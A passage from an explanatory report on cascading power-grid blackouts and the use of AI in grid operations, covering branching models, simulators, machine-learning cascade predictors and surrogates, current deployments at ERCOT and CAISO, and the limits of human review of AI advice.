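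Researchers compared 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 with avalanches in a simulated sandpile and found that the two size distributions had nearly the same shape. In both records, the sizes of events far apart in time were slightly correlated. Weather had triggered about half of the blackouts, but leaving those out did not change the distribution. This suggests that the size of a blackout depends more on the state of the grid than on the kind of trigger.

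Weron and Simonsen's *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005) disputed the sandpile comparison. In 19 years of data, they found that blackouts varied with the seasons and that the gaps between them did not follow the sandpile's exponential pattern. Carreras and colleagues replied in their 2016 analysis that the gaps fit randomly timed triggers whose rate changes slowly over the years. They added that the timing of triggers depends on what disturbs the grid, so it can't show whether the grid organises itself.

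That reply addresses the objection about timing but doesn't prove the theory. The longer record still showed mild long-term memory in the east, but the evidence in the west was inconclusive. Other processes can also produce heavy tails, and the existence of the heavy tail is much better established than any explanation of it.

If this disputed theory is right, a tool that prevents small blackouts may also let companies load the grid more heavily, until the risk of a large blackout returns.

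### The branching model

Engineers use branching models to estimate how far line outages will spread, as epidemiologists do for a disease that starts from one case. In these models, each outage causes a random number of further outages, and λ (lambda) is the average number. In the three-line city, the first outage causes no others at 720 MW and two at 900 MW. λ is an average over many such situations.

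If λ is below 1, one initial outage causes λ more on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. When λ is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a cascade can grow until every line has failed.

Suppose a grid has 100 independent triggers a year and λ is 0.8. The expected total is 500 outages a year. One more trigger adds five, on average. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.85 adds about 167, because it lengthens the chain that follows every trigger. The chance of a large cascade rises even more sharply. If the number of further outages each outage directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, the same increase in λ roughly quadruples the chance that a single outage grows into 100 or more.

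An AI system that wrongly disconnects a line adds one trigger. If it instead reduces margin across the whole grid, it raises λ for every trigger, including lightning and falling trees.

### What outage records show about λ

*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) fitted the model to nine years of outages on a grid with about 200 lines, using a single value of λ for the whole cascade. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) let λ vary and used a larger record of 8,864 automatic line outages over ten years at one North American utility. It started a new cascade when more than an hour passed between outages, and a new stage within a cascade when more than a minute passed.

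The average λ was 0.29, so one initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, including itself. But λ rose steeply as cascades continued. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, which gives a λ of 0.18 for the first step. The next three values were 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and later ones settled around 0.75. Most cascades stop almost at once, but the few that continue become more likely to keep going. When Dobson and Carreras put the rising values into the model, it closely reproduced the recorded distribution of cascade sizes. They also calculated that reducing λ at an early stage does more to prevent long cascades than the same reduction later.

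Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, measured how conditions change the odds of a large cascade, defined as one with ten or more stages. He used 14 years of outage data from one utility and grouped the outages in the same way.

| Condition | Share of cascades that were large |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| Peak hours | 1.0% |
| Storms | 3.7% |

Both studies group outages by time alone. If a storm brings down two unrelated lines within an hour, the method counts them as one cascade, so part of the storm figure reflects the weather rather than one outage causing another.

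This approach needs less data than estimating the average size of a blackout directly, which would take decades. Dobson estimated that about 1,000 cascades, most of them a single stage long, are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. The utility in his study recorded that many in about two years.

The branching model predicts how many lines will fail but not which ones. For that, engineers need a simulator that includes the network.

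### Two kinds of simulator

A steady-state simulator removes a line, recalculates how power divides among the remaining lines, disconnects any that are overloaded, and repeats until nothing more fails. Most steady-state simulators use a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which treats voltage as constant and ignores reactive power. A dynamic simulator models how the grid changes over time, including generator speeds and relay actions.

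Researchers in Britain, Cyprus and the United States ran both steady-state and dynamic simulators on an invented grid with 200 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. They used mainly the steady-state simulator on a 2,000-bus grid because the dynamic one was so slow.

| | Steady-state simulator | Dynamic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of spread it covers | Overload; shortages and surpluses in islands, in simplified form | Overload, frequency collapse, loss of synchronism |
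| What it leaves out | Voltage problems, relay faults, what happens between one steady state and the next | Voltage problems, relay faults |
| Time for 1,000 cascades, 200 buses | A few minutes | Nearly an hour |
| Time for 1,000 cascades, 2,000 buses | A few minutes | Five days |

On the 200-bus grid, both simulators showed risk rising sharply once demand passed a certain level, and both ranked most operating conditions similarly. But the dynamic simulator always gave a higher risk, and the sharp rise began at lower demand. The steady-state simulator is therefore useful for comparing conditions but tends to understate the risk.

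Both models leave out voltage problems, so neither could have reproduced the Iberian blackout, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right about real grids. Dobson, Newman and Reynolds-Barredo (2016) argue in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* that real outage data are essential for judging whether such models are valid.

### Moving power away from critical lines

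The same researchers used their simulators to test how the choice of power stations affects the risk of a cascade. They chose the cheapest combination that kept the grid N-1 secure. This is closer to what operators do than scaling every generator up or down with demand, as earlier studies had usually done. They then disconnected two lines at once and measured how much demand the grid lost.

Risk was high at peak demand, as expected, but it also rose when demand was 50 to 70 per cent of normal. At those times a few cheap, large power stations supplied most of the grid, and the lines leading from them were heavily loaded. At 60 per cent of normal demand, cascades involving the five most heavily used lines accounted for 42 per cent of the total risk. All these schedules met the N-1 standard. A scheduling program that minimises cost subject to N-1, whether or not it uses AI, can therefore choose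 a plan with a high risk of cascades.

To find the critical lines, the researchers lowered the limit on each line in turn by an amount equal to 1 per cent of total demand and recalculated the risk. They then shifted power away from the lines where this had helped most. Moving power equal to 1 per cent of demand cut the risk by up to 80 per cent. Restricting the five most critical lines worked almost as well as restricting all 245.

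At 140 per cent of normal demand, the remedy cut the risk by about half at best, and relieving some lines increased the risk because the power moved onto others that were already strained. The researchers tested the remedy only on the invented 200-bus grid and did not calculate the cost of running more expensive power stations.

### How machine learning predicts cascades

A trained model can estimate the outcome of a cascade much faster than a simulator can calculate it. Sami and Naeini divide these models by whether they predict a cascade's final size, timing or path. Large real cascades are too rare to train on, so researchers generally use simulated ones.

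In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 buses. They combined a language model with a graph neural network, which learns from how the grid's lines connect. The system used the first four steps of a cascade to predict which of four size classes it would end in. Its F1 score was 0.94 on the smaller grid and 0.92 on the larger. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

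A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, also scored 0.94 on the 118-bus grid, but only 0.79 on the 300-bus grid. Even the combined system missed about a fifth of the largest cascades on the larger grid. When the researchers trained it on the 118-bus grid and tested it on the 300-bus grid, its accuracy was 0.72. Giving it 1,000 labelled examples from the new grid raised its accuracy to 0.83.

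Simple methods also did well in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Systems* (Guo and Xing, 2026). On a 39-bus grid, the most accurate method looked up the most similar past cases, although it was the slowest. The paper's graph neural network predicted which lines would end up out of service with an error of up to 14 per cent.

In *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, Zhou, Li and Lu (2026) ranked lines by vulnerability instead. They trained one model on simplified versions of the Portuguese, German and French grids and applied it to six European grids without retraining. The lines it ranked in the top tenth had an average vulnerability of 0.441 in separate simulated cascades, compared with 0.215 for lines chosen by a standard measure of how much power they carry. The model also reproduced cascades with a perfect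 F1 score, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this was not a prediction, because the model's input already included when each line failed.

A predictor's high scores on simulated cascades don't carry over directly to a control room, because large cascades are far rarer on a real grid. In the 118-bus data of Biswas and Naeini, 44 per cent of cascades took out more than 30 per cent of the lines. If only 1 in 200 cascades became large, a predictor that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

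A model trained on simulated cascades also omits whatever the simulator omits. Biswas and Naeini, like Zhou and colleagues, trained their models on DC power flow simulations, in which cascades spread only through overloads. The training data therefore included no voltage collapses and no power stations disconnecting because of a wrong relay setting. Testing on cascades from the same simulator can't reveal this gap, because a model that reproduced the simulator perfectly would get a perfect score.

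Researchers can check a simulator against real records, for example by comparing its λ at each stage with the recorded values. But these records cover only the kinds of cascade that have already happened. The European system had never had an overvoltage cascade before April 2025, so researchers could not have learned from its earlier records that a simulator lacked that mechanism.

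## Where is AI used on power grids, and what has it done so far?

As of late 2026, grid operators use AI mostly to forecast, search documents and flag problems in plans. People still make the important decisions, and fixed-rule devices such as relays still do the fastest switching. The damage a faulty AI system could do depends largely on its control authority, meaning whether it may only inform people, recommend an action, act after someone approves, or act alone. For example, a program that wrongly calculates that a line is overloaded would display a false number if it may only inform people, but could disconnect a working line if it may act alone.

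*AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators around the world. Seventy per cent used AI to manage and plan equipment and 54 per cent to develop the grid, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it as an adviser. CSIS gives no separate figures for Europe or China, so it is unclear from the paper whether operators there have gone further.

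### Systems that inform

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that meets about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand. In August 2025 it was using two trained forecasting tools, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold. The other predicts the demand of large flexible customers, which can change their consumption at short notice.

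Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each forecast averages seven fairly simple models, and a neural network supplies an extra forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT describes both tools as aids for staff who analyse problems in the market. The tools can still affect reliability, because staff who trust a forecast that is too high may expect power that the batteries can't supply.

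ERCOT lists 14 further uses that it is only considering, such as predicting equipment failures and finding the source of oscillations. It calls its own data incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and few of its staff are trained in machine learning. PJM, which coordinates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has enormous potential but that the industry won't realise all of it overnight.

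Utilities also use AI to look for physical problems. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, says that Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for inspections and for finding equipment faults early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. Trees disabled three of FirstEnergy's main lines in 2003, so this work could prevent a cascade from starting.

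### Systems that recommend

Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the most detailed account of AI in daily grid work. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which worked with the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) to build the software he describes. CAISO is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States.

Companies that want to take a power station or line out of service send CAISO a request, and its analysts check whether the grid can spare the equipment. More than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages.

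AI agents now screen the next day's outage requests overnight. They check how each outage is modelled, estimate its effect on the market, compare it with past outages and flag anomalies in a report. Khuhro says a nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures and monitor critical outages. Human reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation, and they make the final decision.

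The outages that planners overlooked before the 2011 blackout show why this task matters for cascades. Catching such conflicts would restore some of the grid's margin, but relying on a tool that missed them could reduce it. Khuhro reports how fast the screening is but not how often it misses a harmful outage. At the 2026 conference where CAISO presented the system, someone asked how to test for missed events, and the panel recommended comparing the AI results with those of older methods and keeping people involved.

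CSIS describes AI tools for the electricity sector as still at the pilot stage. CAISO's system appears to be an exception, as it is reportedly in daily use. A CAISO employee presented the system, so that claim doesn't come only from the vendor, but Khuhro cites no independent test of the system's accuracy.

AI also helps with interconnection studies, which calculate whether a new power station or large customer can connect without overloading the grid. Utility Dive reports that National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE in New York to help free up capacity for large customers.

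Assistants that advise operators on live problems are less mature. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed one in which language-model agents work through the steps an operator would take. They check for overloads and voltage problems, look for other routes for the power, and check generator limits. They then run contingency analysis on the action they recommend. Conventional physics software does this analysis, so it should catch a remedy that would overload a line, as long as the grid data are correct and up to date.

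### Acting after approval and acting alone

None of the deployments that ERCOT and Khuhro describe uses AI to prepare an order to switch a line or adjust a generator on the transmission network and carry it out once an operator agrees. None controls transmission equipment alone, either. CAISO's system includes what Khuhro calls "autonomous agents", which an event can start without a request from a person, but they only analyse, monitor and advise. ERCOT's report lists controlling frequency and voltage and restoring a grid after a blackout only as possible uses of reinforcement learning across the industry.

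AI systems have more independence when they manage equipment in homes and businesses. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many small devices, such as rooftop solar panels, electric vehicles, thermostats and home batteries. Nobody could approve every adjustment to thousands of devices, so the software has to act alone. According to CSIS, recent advances in AI have made coordination on this scale possible. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning to manage customers' demand and small energy sources.

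Neither source gives the number of devices that trained models control directly. In some virtual power plants, a trained model may only supply a forecast while fixed rules control the devices. Either way, virtual power plants could grow large. CSIS cites a Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10 to 20 per cent of US peak demand by 2030. A wrong command to one thermostat is harmless, but if every thermostat received it, the effect could be as sudden as the loss of a power station.

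### What is the Genesis Mission funding?

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In July 2026 it selected 278 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project on nuclear energy. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that most of the others involve small teams in a first phase. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award.

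The main grid project is much smaller than the nuclear one. Brookhaven Lab, a government laboratory in New York State, will lead a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop GridFM, a surrogate model that estimates how power would flow in different situations. Its partners include New York's grid operator and several utilities. The immediate purpose is to plan connections for new loads, and the goal is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

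That speed could also help researchers study cascades. A grid with 1,000 lines and generators has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At its target speed, GridFM could check the pairs in under a minute and the groups of three in about four hours. The results would be useful only if the model were accurate for a badly damaged grid, which may look very different from the model's training examples.

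The available speed claims come from people responsible for the work. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the project, said it had already achieved speed-ups of up to 1,000 times, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, cited a 100-fold speed-up in power-flow calculations in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. Gil also described agents, still in development, that would help developers correct interconnection applications before submitting them. Grid operators say 80 to 90 per cent of applications are deficient.

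Another Genesis project, led by Arizona State University, will build a planning tool to assess thousands of scenarios involving extreme weather and changing demand (T&D World, *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*). The programme is also funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In October 2026 the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million, but none of those listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* concerns grid operations.

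### Could AI make the grid more reliable?

AI could find some errors that people and fixed rules miss. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong data entering the program that sets generators' output. Its rule-based checks were slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that combines statistical tests with trained models, and says early results show faster diagnosis.

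Some alarm failures can be detected without AI. In 2003, a simple timer that sounded when the alarm program stopped responding could have warned FirstEnergy's operators.

Better forecasts could give operators more time to prepare. Some demand forecasts were too low before both the 2003 and 2011 blackouts. CSIS also describes AI tools that use local weather to calculate how much current a line can carry. Such a tool could have corrected FirstEnergy's generous line ratings in 2003.

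The same tools let operators raise the limit on a cool or windy day. That is a large part of their commercial appeal, because congestion on transmission lines costs more than $20 billion a year in the United States. Using the extra capacity to carry more power makes the grid cheaper to run, but reliability improves only if the new ratings correct limits that were too high, or if operators keep some of the added capacity in reserve.

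AI can also help operators who have more information than they can handle. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operations. The group's report discusses data overload and operators' mental load. In 2003, an AI assistant that linked the circuit-breaker signals on MISO's screens could have alerted staff immediately that a line was out.

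These are plausible benefits, but the evidence so far consists mainly of faster work. Neither ERCOT nor Khuhro reports a blackout that AI prevented.

### Has AI caused any outages?

No publicly known investigation has attributed a cascade or a large outage to an AI system. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC found the North American grid continued to perform reliably in 2025. That finding covers the grid as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

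AI has already been involved in grid disturbances as a source of demand. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its highest-level alert in 2026 after events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disconnected within seconds. The alert covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines as electricity customers, so these events were not cases of an AI system mismanaging the grid.

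The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that grid AI is safe. Most of the systems in use have had little authority, so they have had few chances to trigger a cascade directly. Their record as advisers is a poor guide to how they would perform if operators let them switch lines.

They have also been in use for too short a time. If blackouts above 10,000 MW occur at random and at the rate recorded on the western North American grid, there is about an 84 per cent chance of seeing none in any two years. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 70 per cent. Two years without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI had made the grid more dangerous or safer.

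Investigators might also miss AI's role. They could record that a forecast was too low without asking whether a trained model had produced it. Missing fault recordings, as at some Spanish plants in 2025, can hide the cause of a disconnection. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press reports, which are unlikely to cover a control-room error that left no customers without power.

Regulators may not know where AI is in use, either. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive reports. The commission's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It doesn't require a system to have learned from data, so the lists may mix trained models with fixed-rule software unless the utilities say which is which.

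## How could AI forecasts and advice leave a grid exposed?

An AI system that can only inform people or recommend actions still helps determine how many power stations run the next day, which failures engineers study and how an operator responds to an alarm. If its output is wrong and nobody notices, the grid can lose its N-1 security, and an ordinary fault can then start a cascade.

### Forecasts that fail on the worst days

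Many large power stations need hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. They schedule enough to meet the demand that wind and solar won't cover, plus a reserve for forecast errors and breakdowns. If demand is higher than forecast, the reserve makes up the difference, leaving less to replace a power station that trips. By then operators can turn only to fast-starting plants, imports and customers who agree to use less. Imports put more load on the lines. San Diego was relying heavily on imports the day of the 2011 blackout, when demand was above the forecast.

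A forecast can also predict total demand correctly but misjudge where it will occur. Suppose it is 180 MW too low for the three-line city and 180 MW too high for the surrounding countryside. The errors cancel out in the regional total, but the lines into the city have to carry 900 MW instead of the forecast 720 MW. That is above their secure total of 800 MW, and the spare power stations are outside the city, so their power would have to come in over the same lines.

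Average accuracy is a poor measure of either problem. Suppose two models forecast the city's daily peak for a year, each with an average error of 2 per cent. One misses by 2 per cent every day, which is 18 MW when demand is 900 MW. The other misses by 1.75 per cent on 360 days and by 20 per cent on five very hot days, when it predicts 720 MW and demand reaches 900 MW. A planner who compared only the averages would see no difference, although the second model leaves the city insecure on five days a year.

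Errors also do more damage when they happen together. Suppose a region has ten wind farms, and the forecast error for each has a standard deviation of 50 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of about 158 MW (50 × √10). If all ten forecasts rely on the same weather model and go wrong together, the total error has a standard deviation of 500 MW. A reserve sized for independent errors would then be less than a third of what the region needed.

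Grid operators' forecasts have gone wrong together in hot weather, as several in the Midwest did before the 2003 blackout. No investigation has tied those errors to a trained model, but trained models are vulnerable to the same problem because their training data include few of the most extreme days. ERCOT credits machine learning with making its forecasts more accurate and reliable. It also averages several models, which reduces their independent errors but can't correct an error in a weather forecast they all use.

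New kinds of demand make past records less useful. Demand forecasts usually depend on the weather and the time of day. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that a data centre's consumption follows its computing work instead.

Operators can detect forecast errors during the day by comparing the forecast with measured demand. If they notice an error in the morning, they may have enough time to start another plant.

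### How a small average error can hide a large violation

Optimal power flow calculates the output of each generator that gives the lowest total cost while keeping lines, voltages and generators within their limits. Engineers would like to run it for thousands of possible situations, but conventional programs are slow. Surrogate models can be thousands of times faster.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* how misleading neural networks' average accuracy can be. They trained networks on the simplified DC version of the optimal power flow problem for seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The average error was below 1 per cent of the generators' operating range on every grid.

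In their models, the neural network set the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which had to supply whatever power was missing. The 118-bus grid had 19 generators, so if the network set the other 18 each 10 MW too low, the slack generator would have to produce an extra 180 MW, which could take it past its limit. The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks they trained.

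Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the worst case. The 118-bus grid had 99 separate loads, and even if each could only be high or low, there would be more than 10²⁹ combinations. Venzke and colleagues instead analysed the structure of the neural network. Each artificial neuron outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so they could rewrite the whole network as linear equations with an on-off variable for each neuron. An optimisation program then searched for the pattern of demand that caused the largest violation and proved that no pattern in the permitted range was worse.

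On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation among 100,000 sampled cases was 149.4 MW. The proven worst case was 997.8 MW, or 23.5 per cent of the grid's maximum demand. The gap was proportionally wider for line limits, at 15.6 MW in the samples and 510.8 MW in the proven worst case.

A proven worst case may be unlikely to occur. The researchers let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum, but real loads tend to rise and fall together, so some of the worst patterns may never occur. The worst cases also lay at the edges of the permitted range. On three of the grids, narrowing the range by eight percentage points at each end reduced the worst cases by more than 80 per cent. A company could therefore train a model on a wider range of conditions than it expects in use.

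### What researchers can now guarantee

Later work tried to reduce the worst violations during training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) penalised violations of generator limits and reduced the worst of them by at least 25 per cent. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, addressed the full problem, which includes voltage and reactive power. They calculated an upper bound on the worst violation during training and trained the network to lower that bound.

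The table compares the two methods. It gives voltage violations in per unit, where 1.0 is the normal voltage, so a violation of 0.05 means the voltage is beyond the limit by 5 per cent of its normal value.

| Model and grid | Limit | Average violation | Largest in samples | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, 118 buses | Generator output | 8.2 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
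| Venzke and colleagues, 300 buses | Generator output | 15.3 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |
| Giraud and colleagues, 793 buses, ordinary training | Voltage | Below 0.001 | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Giraud and colleagues, 793 buses, worst-case training | Voltage | Below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The 53.0 means that the method couldn't rule out a violation of 53 times the normal voltage, not that anyone expects one. Giraud and colleagues describe some of their ceilings as loose. The real worst case for that model lies between 0.01 and 53.0, which is too wide a range for an engineer to judge whether the model is safe.

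Worst-case training greatly narrowed the range, although the largest violation in the samples rose. On a 57-bus grid, the training removed line violations entirely. But Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.35 may be too large for widespread use. That is several times the 0.06 margin between normal voltage and the lower limit on many test grids.

Many evaluations still emphasise averages. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for optimal power flow models, averages violations over all test cases in its main feasibility score. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) also gives the 95th percentile and the maximum. For one common type of graph neural network, the largest violation of generators' reactive-power limits was more than 12 times the median.

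### False reassurance

A surrogate is most dangerous when it makes an unsafe grid look safe. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for such cases on a 14-bus grid. He trained a leading type of surrogate on 48,600 solved examples, then looked for the smallest change to an example that would make it predict an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was well below the limit.

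The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. In these cases the surrogate typically predicted a voltage between 0.94 and 0.96 per unit, at or above the lower limit of 0.94, while the true voltage was 0.90. Most cases required changes to only one or two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough.

Parker's cases show that such errors exist, but they don't show how often the errors would happen by accident. An optimisation program could find them more often than chance would, because it looks for the cheapest settings that the surrogate accepts, including any it accepts by mistake.

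The risk grows when the grid's layout changes, as it does at each step of a cascade. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) explains that losing a line changes the physical relationship between inputs and outputs, so a surrogate fitted to one layout becomes systematically wrong on another.

Giving a model the new layout as an input helps only partly. *Loop-OPF* (2026) tested two such models on outages absent from their training data. On three congested networks, their worst line-flow violation averaged between 2.5 and 17.6 per cent. The paper's own method kept the figure to 1.6 per cent or less, including on a 1,354-bus network.

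Moving a surrogate to a different grid is harder still. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained models on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced one model's error by up to 54.6 per cent, but models trained on all three small grids still performed worse than those trained on the large one. Adding random outages to the training data sometimes made the models worse.

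### Missed contingencies

In contingency screening, a fast program picks out which of thousands of possible failures need a full simulation. A false alarm only wastes some computer time, but if the program misses a failure, nobody simulates it and the operators don't prepare for it.

In *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks*, Roy (2026) trained a model to rank combinations of failures on a 118-bus grid by severity. The model was about 158 times faster than the original simulator, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.849 with the simulator's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Roy recommends checking the selected cases in the full simulator. This would catch harmless cases that the model ranked too high, but it would miss severe cases that the model ranked too low to be selected.

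Older methods miss cases too. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) notes that conventional fast screening often relies on DC power flow, which can't represent voltage accurately. An imperfect trained model could still be an improvement. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports that researchers have also designed neural networks for screening with guarantees against missed cases.

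### Language models as assistants

Language models can make up facts about a grid. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) describes models that assume nonexistent connections between parts of a network, get calculations wrong, recommend actions that break operating limits, and answer confidently when essential information is missing. The researchers wrote 200 questions in five categories and tested ten models on them. Reliability varied by category and improved when the models had a verified description of the network and could correct their numbers with a conventional power-flow program.

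Such tools help only if the model chooses the right one. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that reads a request to connect to the grid and runs the necessary studies with conventional simulators. In 50 test scenarios on a 118-bus grid, the agent interpreted every request correctly but chose the right tool only 84 per cent of the time. An agent that checks for overloads when it should have checked whether generators stay synchronised can report accurate results and still miss a stability problem. If a company approves a large new customer on the basis of those results, the grid may run with less margin for years.

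An AI assistant could also rely on outdated procedures. Suppose an operator asks how long a line can stay overloaded, and the assistant finds an old document that allows 20 minutes, although the company has since cut the limit to 10. Experienced operators might not question the answer, because it used to be correct.

An assistant that summarises alarms could also leave out an important one. Grid operators would then be missing information, as FirstEnergy's were in 2003, but their screens would be full of recent messages, which would make it look as if everything was working.

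### Do people rely too much on automated advice?

Some of the clearest experiments come from outside the electricity industry. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters did so, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

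Another experiment used a simulated industrial process. Participants got used to a decision aid that worked perfectly, and then it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Both failures hurt their performance, but the wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more. For a grid operator, an assistant that fails visibly may be safer than one that keeps giving plausible but wrong advice.

There is less direct evidence from control rooms. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who rated an AI system's help more highly also accepted its suggestions more often. This is only a correlation, and accepting good advice isn't over-reliance.

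People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI answering questions. The AI misled people in 1.7 per cent of the cases where it could have, while people missed its help in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped. The paper also cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many kinds of AI system.

Given those results, operators are unlikely to accept all of a machine's advice. But people answering questions get frequent feedback, while an operator might see very few mistakes. If an assistant makes ten recommendations per shift and one in a thousand is wrong, an operator will see an error about once every 100 shifts, and months of good advice could make checking seem pointless.

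Operators may also lose the skill they need to check the AI's advice. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) ranks over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and recommends regular training and solving problems by hand. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on. Both concerns are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of lost skill among grid operators.

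### When does human review work?

For some tasks, having engineers review AI output before anyone acts on it is a good safeguard. The GridOptions tool at TenneT, a European grid operator, recommends remedies for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the tool as leaving people in full control. With that much notice, an operator can test a remedy in a conventional program before using it.

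*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar process in which a dispatcher monitors the grid every five minutes. The dispatcher can accept a recommendation, ask for more information or simulate an alternative by hand. Manual simulation is practical when an overload is hours away, but much less so when lines are already tripping.

| Task | Time for review | Independent check |
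|---|---|---|
| Connection study | Weeks or months | Full conventional simulation |
| Next day's outages | Hours | Conventional contingency analysis |
| Remedy for an expected overload | Up to a day | Power-flow calculation |
| Alarm summary during a fast disturbance | Seconds or minutes | Original alarms, if anyone has time to read them |

The check also has to use separate information. In 2003, a second program would not have helped MISO if it had used the same incorrect list of lines in service. An engineer who reads only the assistant's explanation has even less to check the answer against, because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation.

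A heavy workload can turn review into a formality. At CAISO, analysts have a combined 40 hours a day to review about 700 outage requests, which is less than three and a half minutes per request. AI screening could let them spend longer on the difficult ones. If a company cut the analysts' hours instead, they might have time to review only the requests the AI flagged, and would probably not discover the ones it missed. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) reports that operators already face narrower safety margins and growing demands for information. Those pressures make AI assistance attractive but leave operators less time to check it.

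AI can still save time when its output is checked independently. Giraud and colleagues tested one design that used a neural network to choose generator settings, then ran a conventional power-flow calculation to find the resulting voltages and line flows. On the 793-bus grid, it was 140 times faster than conventional optimisation. The design without that calculation was about 60,000 times faster, but its users would have had to trust the neural network's own estimate of the voltages.

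## How could an AI controller spread a fault?

In the deployments that ERCOT and Khuhro describe, people and fixed-rule devices switch the transmission lines. Engineers therefore know how trained controllers behave in an emergency mostly from simulations, in which some controllers have stopped cascades and others have made them larger.

### How a controller learns to run a grid

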